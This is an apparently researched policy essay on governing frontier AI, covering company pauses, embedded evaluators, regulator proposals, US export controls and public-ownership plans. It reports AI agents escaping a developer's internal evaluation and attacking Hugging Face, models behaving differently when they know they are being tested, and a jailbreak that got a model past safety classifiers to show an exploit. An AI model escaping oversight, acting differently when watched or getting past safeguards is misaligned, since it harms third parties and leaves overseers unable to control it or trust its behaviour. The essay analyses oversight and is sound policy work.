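In each case the company itself decided to pause. None of these accounts mentions a law or regulator's order requiring a pause, and outside evaluators had no power to impose one. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced its two-week halt. Both companies were under heavy public and political pressure by then, so the pauses were not purely voluntary, but nobody can say how much the pressure mattered.

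These pauses count in favour of private control, since the companies gave up time while competing for customers. But they depended on managers who knew about the problem and chose to act, and the same managers decide when the pause ends.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing just before a model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before the public sees it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every agent it runs, which a test of the model alone doesn't reveal. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo provides this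 kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the timing of the 2026 incidents supports that conclusion.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. On 15 October it said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard more easily than Accenture, which has been a business partner of Anthropic since 2025. However, Accenture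 is so large that Anthropic can be only a small part of its income.

The METR team has six people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A typical nuclear site has only two resident inspectors, but they watch slowly changing machinery under detailed rules, with support from the rest of the NRC. A METR evaluator has to work out what to look for while the company trains the next model. The nuclear industry's own inspectorate, INPO, had more than 400 employees within about six years of its founding.

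OpenAI's start was rougher. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If they are, their fear could damage the evaluations more than any limit on documents, because staff can know things that documents omit, as did the engineers who raised the alarm at BART and the controllers who worried about helicopters near Reagan National Airport.

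On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four good choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less. The agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI may still widen the access.

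Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. If a company claimed to monitor every agent it runs internally, for example, the evaluators could compare the list of running agents with the monitoring records and look for gaps. This resembles the "effective challenge" that American regulators asked of banks. Embedded evaluators may well have the skill to find faults, but it is less certain that they have the authority to get them fixed. They can publish or complain but can't stop a training run, and in most cases their funding has to come from within the industry they assess.

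### What the record can and can't show

Some facts about the incidents are reasonably well established, such as the number of agents METR counted, the dates of the disclosures and the length of the completed pauses. Nobody has measured whether any law, audit or accord made such incidents less likely, and most of the rules are too new for that. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the accord's first deadline is at the end of December.

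California's law has been in force for almost a year, but the same few developers serve every state, so there is no group outside the law to compare them with. All the known breaches happened after the law took effect, but agents also became far more capable over the year, so the timing doesn't show that the law failed.

Developers don't publish how many hours their agents run, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of incidents per hour. The number of disclosures is a poor substitute because, as at French reactors, closer monitoring by embedded evaluators could raise it without any change in safety. A rise in reported AI incidents in 2027 might therefore reflect better detection.

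The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that frontier AI is safe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Five developers over one year give five company-years of data. With no catastrophe in that time, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 3/5, or 0.6 catastrophes per company per year. The true rate is presumably much lower, but the record is too short to establish that, and earlier years become less relevant with each new model.

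### Proposals for a regulator

Several people want to replace this arrangement with something firmer, and most of them copy an institution that already supervises banks, brokers or reactors.

| Institution | Who would inspect | Who would pay | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation, like FINRA | The organisation's testers | The industry | Nobody at first; later, developers would have to take part before release in the US |
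| Commission, like the NRC | The commission's staff | Taxpayers or the industry | The commission, by emergency order |
| Federal charters, like those of banks | Federal inspectors and certified nonprofits | Chartered companies, through fees | Inspectors, by direct order |
| Registered evaluators | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developers | A federal judge, at the department's request |
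| Competing private bodies | Bodies that the government authorises | Presumably the developers that opt in | Nobody directly |

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body similar to FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary until the process was shown to work, after which it would be required for release in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop.

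The main objection is that FINRA works only because a government agency, the SEC, backs it. FINRA's authority also rests on federal securities laws, and there is no comparable law for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the campaign group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing and expects an AI version without that backing to be weaker still. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

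The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* answers part of the first objection. It acknowledges that industry money could corrupt the body, as payments from bond issuers corrupted credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes spending that money on shared testing equipment and keeping it away from the people who decide what counts as safe. It also calls for guaranteed access to models, which developers now grant at their own discretion, one release at a time. These changes are sensible, but they need a law. A review in the last 30 days before release would also miss the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack.

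The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants Congress to create an AI regulator with some features of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also proposed a commission modelled on it. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours a five-member body that could investigate, demand reports, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He leaves open whether the commission should license developers or charge them for its costs.

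Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president. The main difficulty, which he acknowledges, is that the Supreme Court has largely rejected independent agencies, so a president could probably dismiss the commissioners at will. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove them only for good cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 shows how weak such protection may be. Even under presidential control, the commission would have technical staff with a legal right to inspect developers, which American regulators now lack.

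He also suggests that the commission should generally weigh costs against benefits before it makes a rule. Such analysis can go wrong with rare disasters. For British train protection, the result depended heavily on how analysts treated accidents worse than any on record, and AI regulators would have even less data.

**Federal charters.** Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks must. A new authority would charter smaller companies, while those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Companies would also have to build in emergency shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger, which would let an official stop a model faster than any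 other proposal here would.

Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed was too vague to be valid, so these certificates would need specific wording.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't define an "AI company", which is its most obvious weakness. Jayapal would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which could break up Google or Amazon, but the framework doesn't explain how this would apply to particular corporate structures. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the general idea by noting that the government already requires banks, pharmaceutical companies and nuclear plants to meet public conditions before they can operate. This is a fair reply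 to anyone who thinks charters are unheard of, but it doesn't solve the problem of definition or explain why Congress would be a good judge of a company's safety.

The framework isn't yet a bill. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies. Those majorities may also be more receptive to the framework, but Trump could veto anything they pass.

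Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and it could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

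The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer losing control of the model. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

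According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, critics doubt that the government could ever meet this test, and they dislike that developers would pay their own evaluators. The test is at least about risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for damage to occur, but the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met it. The reporting deadline is also so long that an evaluator who noticed that attack on its first day could have waited until it was over and still reported on time.

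Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. There is also a reasonable case for involving a judge, because in June the Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's own newest models without going to court. A judge protects a developer against an arbitrary order, but a workable bill would probably have to let officials stop a model for a few days while the court considers the evidence.

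Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and these bodies could try different standards and methods of checking. Joining would be optional, but developers that met a body's standards would be protected from civil lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

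These bodies might compete by being lenient, since a developer could choose the least demanding one, much as bond issuers could shop around for a favourable credit rating. Ball includes safeguards against this and has the government oversee the bodies. Whether this works depends on how much the government knows about what they are doing. The FAA, for example, oversaw Boeing's engineers but lost track of a critical change to the 737 MAX.

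Ball's best idea may be to regulate the company instead of the model. Developers update models almost weekly, and any threshold based on a model's size soon goes out of date. Company-wide rules could also cover internal training and testing, during which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. His main incentive, legal protection, fits those incidents less well because it covers misuse by customers, and no customer was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

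## Frontier AI: direct orders from the state

Congress has adopted none of these proposals, but an order from the executive branch has already led one company to shut down two models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using them, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

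### The June suspension

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Many of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look harmful. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past the safeguards.

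According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. Officials had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios story that 9to5Mac relayed.

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out every user.

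Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers that Commerce cited. One covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter, however, applied to all foreign nationals and named no military use. The other power allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

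It's doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. When a company gives technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can train a rival model on the answers, but the rules don't count handing over a program's machine-readable code as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

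Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission also covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Howard Lutnick, the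 commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Did the suspension make anyone safer?

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own measurement and covers only that technique.

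The effect on cyberattacks is much less clear. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere throughout the suspension. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have had secret evidence, but it published neither the order nor its reasons at the time.

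The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable, and such a user lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart.

The case does show that the state can act quickly. Commerce stopped the models within three days of their release, faster than California barred Waymo from its freeways. But export law is a poor tool against incidents like the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because it depends on who receives a technology, and an agent can escape from a developer's internal test even if no foreigner has used it.

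### The executive order and OpenAI's delayed release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed a much softer order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft that the administration withdrew in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says it cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

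In late June OpenAI planned a general release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had said OpenAI could release the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models, so it consented under some pressure, though outsiders can't tell how much the threat mattered. The think tank, which usually supports Democrats, also reports that the administration completed the detailed framework for the voluntary reviews in August but didn't publish it. Outsiders therefore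 can't tell what a model must do to pass, or whether OpenAI's 12-day delay improved GPT-5.6 at all.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has also pressured Anthropic over its limits on what its models may do. In July 2025 the company was one of four to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

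On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) calls the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

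The judges in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during combat. The majority held that the law doesn't require bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought it does.

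The court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reason would apply to almost any AI supplier. The refusals are more specific to Anthropic, though it later resolved them.

Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the Pentagon still relies on it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic described in February. The article also cites a CNBC report that American forces had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

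Officials thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak in the export-control case and its restrictions too strong in the Pentagon case. These positions are consistent if the government's main aim is to decide for itself how people use the models.

| Government action in 2026 | What officials wanted | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations, March | Military use of Claude for all lawful purposes | Two procurement laws | One struck down, one upheld |
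| Executive order, 2 June | Early access to test new models | None needed, because access is voluntary | Framework completed but unpublished |
| Export controls, 12 June | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Export law | Lifted after 18 days |
| Request to OpenAI, June | A limited release of GPT-5.6 first | None cited by OpenAI | Broad release cleared 12 days later |

Only the last three actions aimed mainly at preventing misuse of the models. The Pentagon and Anthropic both make safety arguments about unreliable weapons, and Anthropic worries about a model that kills the wrong people as well as one that refuses an order. Neither has published failure rates for Claude in combat. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security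 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their prediction is plausible but untested.

### Government by presidential pressure

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman described this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), before the dispute began. The paper examines cases in which presidents of both parties used their own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress didn't explicitly plan, including President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers. Presidents like this approach because courts defer to them, especially on national security, and because they don't have to publish a draft rule and invite comments, as agencies usually do.

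The authors think the results are less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary regulation. In his Jotwell review, the law professor Richard Murphy highlights their point that a president can choose which experts and interest groups to consult. In Congress, representatives from across the country have to compromise with one another, and agencies have to hear from the people a rule affects.

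Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the criticism to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Strictly speaking, the Anthropic order came from an agency using powers that Congress had given it. But Congress also exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from much of the usual review by courts, so the same weaknesses appear:

- The public could read the order only because Bloomberg published it four days later.
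- Anthropic had no hearing before it lost its newest products, and the controls ended before a court ruled on them.
- Within about six weeks, the administration withdrew one policy, signed another that disclaimed licensing, blocked two models and then approved them.

The usual reply is that legislation is too slow for an urgent danger. The driverless-car bills show how slowly Congress can move, and developers now release several frontier models a year. The Federation of American Scientists describes the June order as flexible and fast, though the order lacks direct power of enforcement. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a new law would have been reckless.

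That argument supports emergency powers, but a legislature can grant those in advance, as with California's power to suspend driverless-car permits. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also called for a process set out in law. Officials may sometimes need secrecy to avoid publicizing a weakness, but they could give the details to a judge in private.

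### How China steers its developers

Chinese law already gives the state a say before AI services are released. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to undergo a security assessment and then register any service that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says this registration system began as a light requirement after release and turned into licensing as officials withheld approval. It warns that voluntary reviews in the United States could also turn into licensing.

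A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, requires developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. Most of the 31 risks the standard lists concern political content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights, so a model could pass and still be good at finding software weaknesses.

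The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other ways the state can influence developers: official guidance, government contracts, partnerships with state-owned companies and access to computing power. State companies are expanding their computing centres, and national plans call for officials to buy and lease capacity. A developer that depends on this capacity has a strong reason to follow official advice, even without a formal order. According to the article, Beijing therefore has little need to seize its AI companies, and doing so could drive away the engineers who make them useful.

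In September 2025 CAISI, an American government body, reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and it tested a downloaded copy of the model, whereas Chinese registration covers the service a company offers in China, including any filters added outside the model. The result, which is more than a year old, is therefore better evidence of the safety of what DeepSeek released to the rest of the world than of how well registration protects users in China.

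### The case for a single project

Some people want the state to go further and put the most advanced AI development into one project, which the government would direct whether or not it held shares in the companies involved. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

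Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state-directed AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks that private companies can't protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and that a government chain of command is better suited than a company's management to make decisions about very powerful AI. He also argues that a secure project would keep its lead for longer and could use some of the extra time to work on safety.

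*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international version, in which one institution would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI and the member states would ban such work everywhere else. The institution would need tight security, a research programme that puts safety first, and a fair way to share the benefits among members. The design depends on the ban, because without it the institution would be another competitor.

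*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a simple model to show why competition matters. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. More safety means slower progress, with both measured on the same scale. Δ is the leader's head start, and *e* is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

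To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. It will hold back only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with no rivals can choose full safety.

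Suppose two American firms are 0.1 apart and mind losing to each other only a little, with *e* at 0.25. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. A Chinese team is 0.4 behind, but *e* between the two countries is 0.8, which would allow a safety level of 0.5. Merging the American firms removes the tighter limit and lowers the risk to 50 per cent. But if China responds with a crash programme and halves the gap to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the original model gives every team the same *e*, but the example shows how ending a race between firms could make a race between states more dangerous.

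China might well respond this way. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments limit its military. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as arms of the state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage an American project rather than let it succeed.

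The security argument for direct state control is also weaker than it looks, because a single site is a more attractive target than several. Governments know more than companies about stopping foreign spies, and a single site is easier to guard. But Soviet spies got detailed bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project, and the American atomic monopoly lasted only until 1949.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who study the risks of advanced AI, tentatively opposed centralising development in one project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They found the effects on racing and security uncertain. With several developers, one company's refusal still matters, and the public can compare their models. A single project's leaders could control the most capable AI in the country without anyone else's cooperation.

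*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, proposes that AI systems should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally and that independent experts should check them for hidden loyalties. It also proposes giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities, so that no single leader could use them alone. These measures would help, but they require outsiders who can inspect a secret project and stop it. The outside safety board at the nuclear weapons plants cannot reliably do either.

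## Frontier AI: proposals for public ownership

Aschenbrenner's project would put the state in charge of AI development whether or not it owned shares. Other proposals start from public ownership, which can take three forms. A government can hold shares in a private developer, a public body can build and run its own model, or the state can nationalise a developer and take over its staff, computers and models.

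Each arrangement gives the government a different kind of power over safety. As a shareholder, it can vote on directors and mergers, but shareholders seldom vote on whether to train or release a model. A public body can stop its own model but not those of other developers. A government that nationalised a developer could order its managers to halt a training run, although rivals could carry on.

No publicly owned developer has yet run a frontier model, so there is no direct safety record to judge.

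### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would require any company with more than $200 million of annual AI revenue to give half of its equity to a federal fund. The bill covers data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is also the European threshold for systemic risk. It would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work.

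Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund and get nothing in return, so an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. If a company underpaid, the penalty would be based on a 60 per cent holding instead of a 50 per cent one.

The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. The same rule could also weaken an existing safeguard at Anthropic, where an independent trust elects a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The fund would apparently receive as many of those shares as the trust holds.

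Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in the companies. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. This protection faces the same obstacle in the Supreme Court as Sunstein's independent commission.

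In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promises that the commission will use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had earlier promised "equal representation" on each board. But the bill filed in the U.S. Senate gives the commission no separate veto. The commission would elect as many directors as its shares allow, and could block decisions only through those directors and ordinary shareholder votes.

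With exactly half of the votes, just short of a majority, the fund could defeat a merger. If it also held half of the board seats, its directors could defeat a proposal to release a new model, because a tied vote normally fails. They would need at least one more director's vote to make managers withdraw a model already in use. Many decisions would never reach the board. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which directors wouldn't normally vote on.

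The bill's boldest safety provision changes directors' duties. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the company's expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. They would have a duty to consider the harm to others that private owners ignore in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. However, public safety is only one of the five goals, and the bill doesn't rank them.

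Another clause could work against safety. To prevent collusion, the bill forbids the commission to vote in a way that coordinates the conduct of competitors, and a pause by all developers at once might count as coordination. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, points out that the fund would have representatives on the board of every company it part-owned. As a common owner, it would otherwise be well placed to end the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

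Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. Spending 5 per cent of that each year would provide $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in dividends, and Sanders admits that many of them aren't profitable. If people expected the commission to pay them $1,000 a year, it would have a strong reason to want the companies to grow quickly.

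The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders could then reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

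### Small stakes and the Intel precedent

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a much smaller public stake, with leading AI companies each giving the government 5 per cent of their equity. President Trump also talked in June about making the public a partner in AI companies. According to a Semafor report relayed in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

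AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. At that valuation, 5 per cent of the company would be worth about $48 billion. Investors quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Such a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

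The main precedent is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid support into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that those shares were worth roughly $41 billion by late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. But Intel's filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. A similar stake in OpenAI would not entitle the government to know that the company's agents had escaped.

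A government can gain some control over a company without owning much of it. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto releases, which would do more for safety than a much larger passive stake.

| Stake | Say in decisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
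| Sanders's fund, 50 per cent | Half of the votes, and as many board seats as they win | In committee |
| OpenAI's idea, 5 per cent of each developer | None specified | A proposal, with no announced deal |
| Intel, 9.9 per cent | None beyond limited shareholder votes | In place since August 2025 |
| US Steel, golden share | Veto over some decisions | In place since 2025 |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Under discussion in the White House |

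The idea of the US government taking a stake in Nvidia surfaced in late November. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, Trump had raised it privately but not with the company, and it was unclear how a deal would work because Nvidia had received no grants like Intel's that the government could convert into shares.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that public shareholding could give the public a say in how AI changes work and public debate. They cite the German carmaker Volkswagen as one of many large firms with a public owner. Volkswagen is a discouraging example for safety. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of its votes, two board seats and the power to block major decisions. Volkswagen still fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions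 test and reduced pollution only during the test. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after outside researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

### Switzerland's public model

A government can get direct control of a model by building one. In September 2025 the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from more than 1,000 languages. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at a time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. They published the finished weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

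Engineers estimate the computing needed for training by allowing six operations for each parameter and token:
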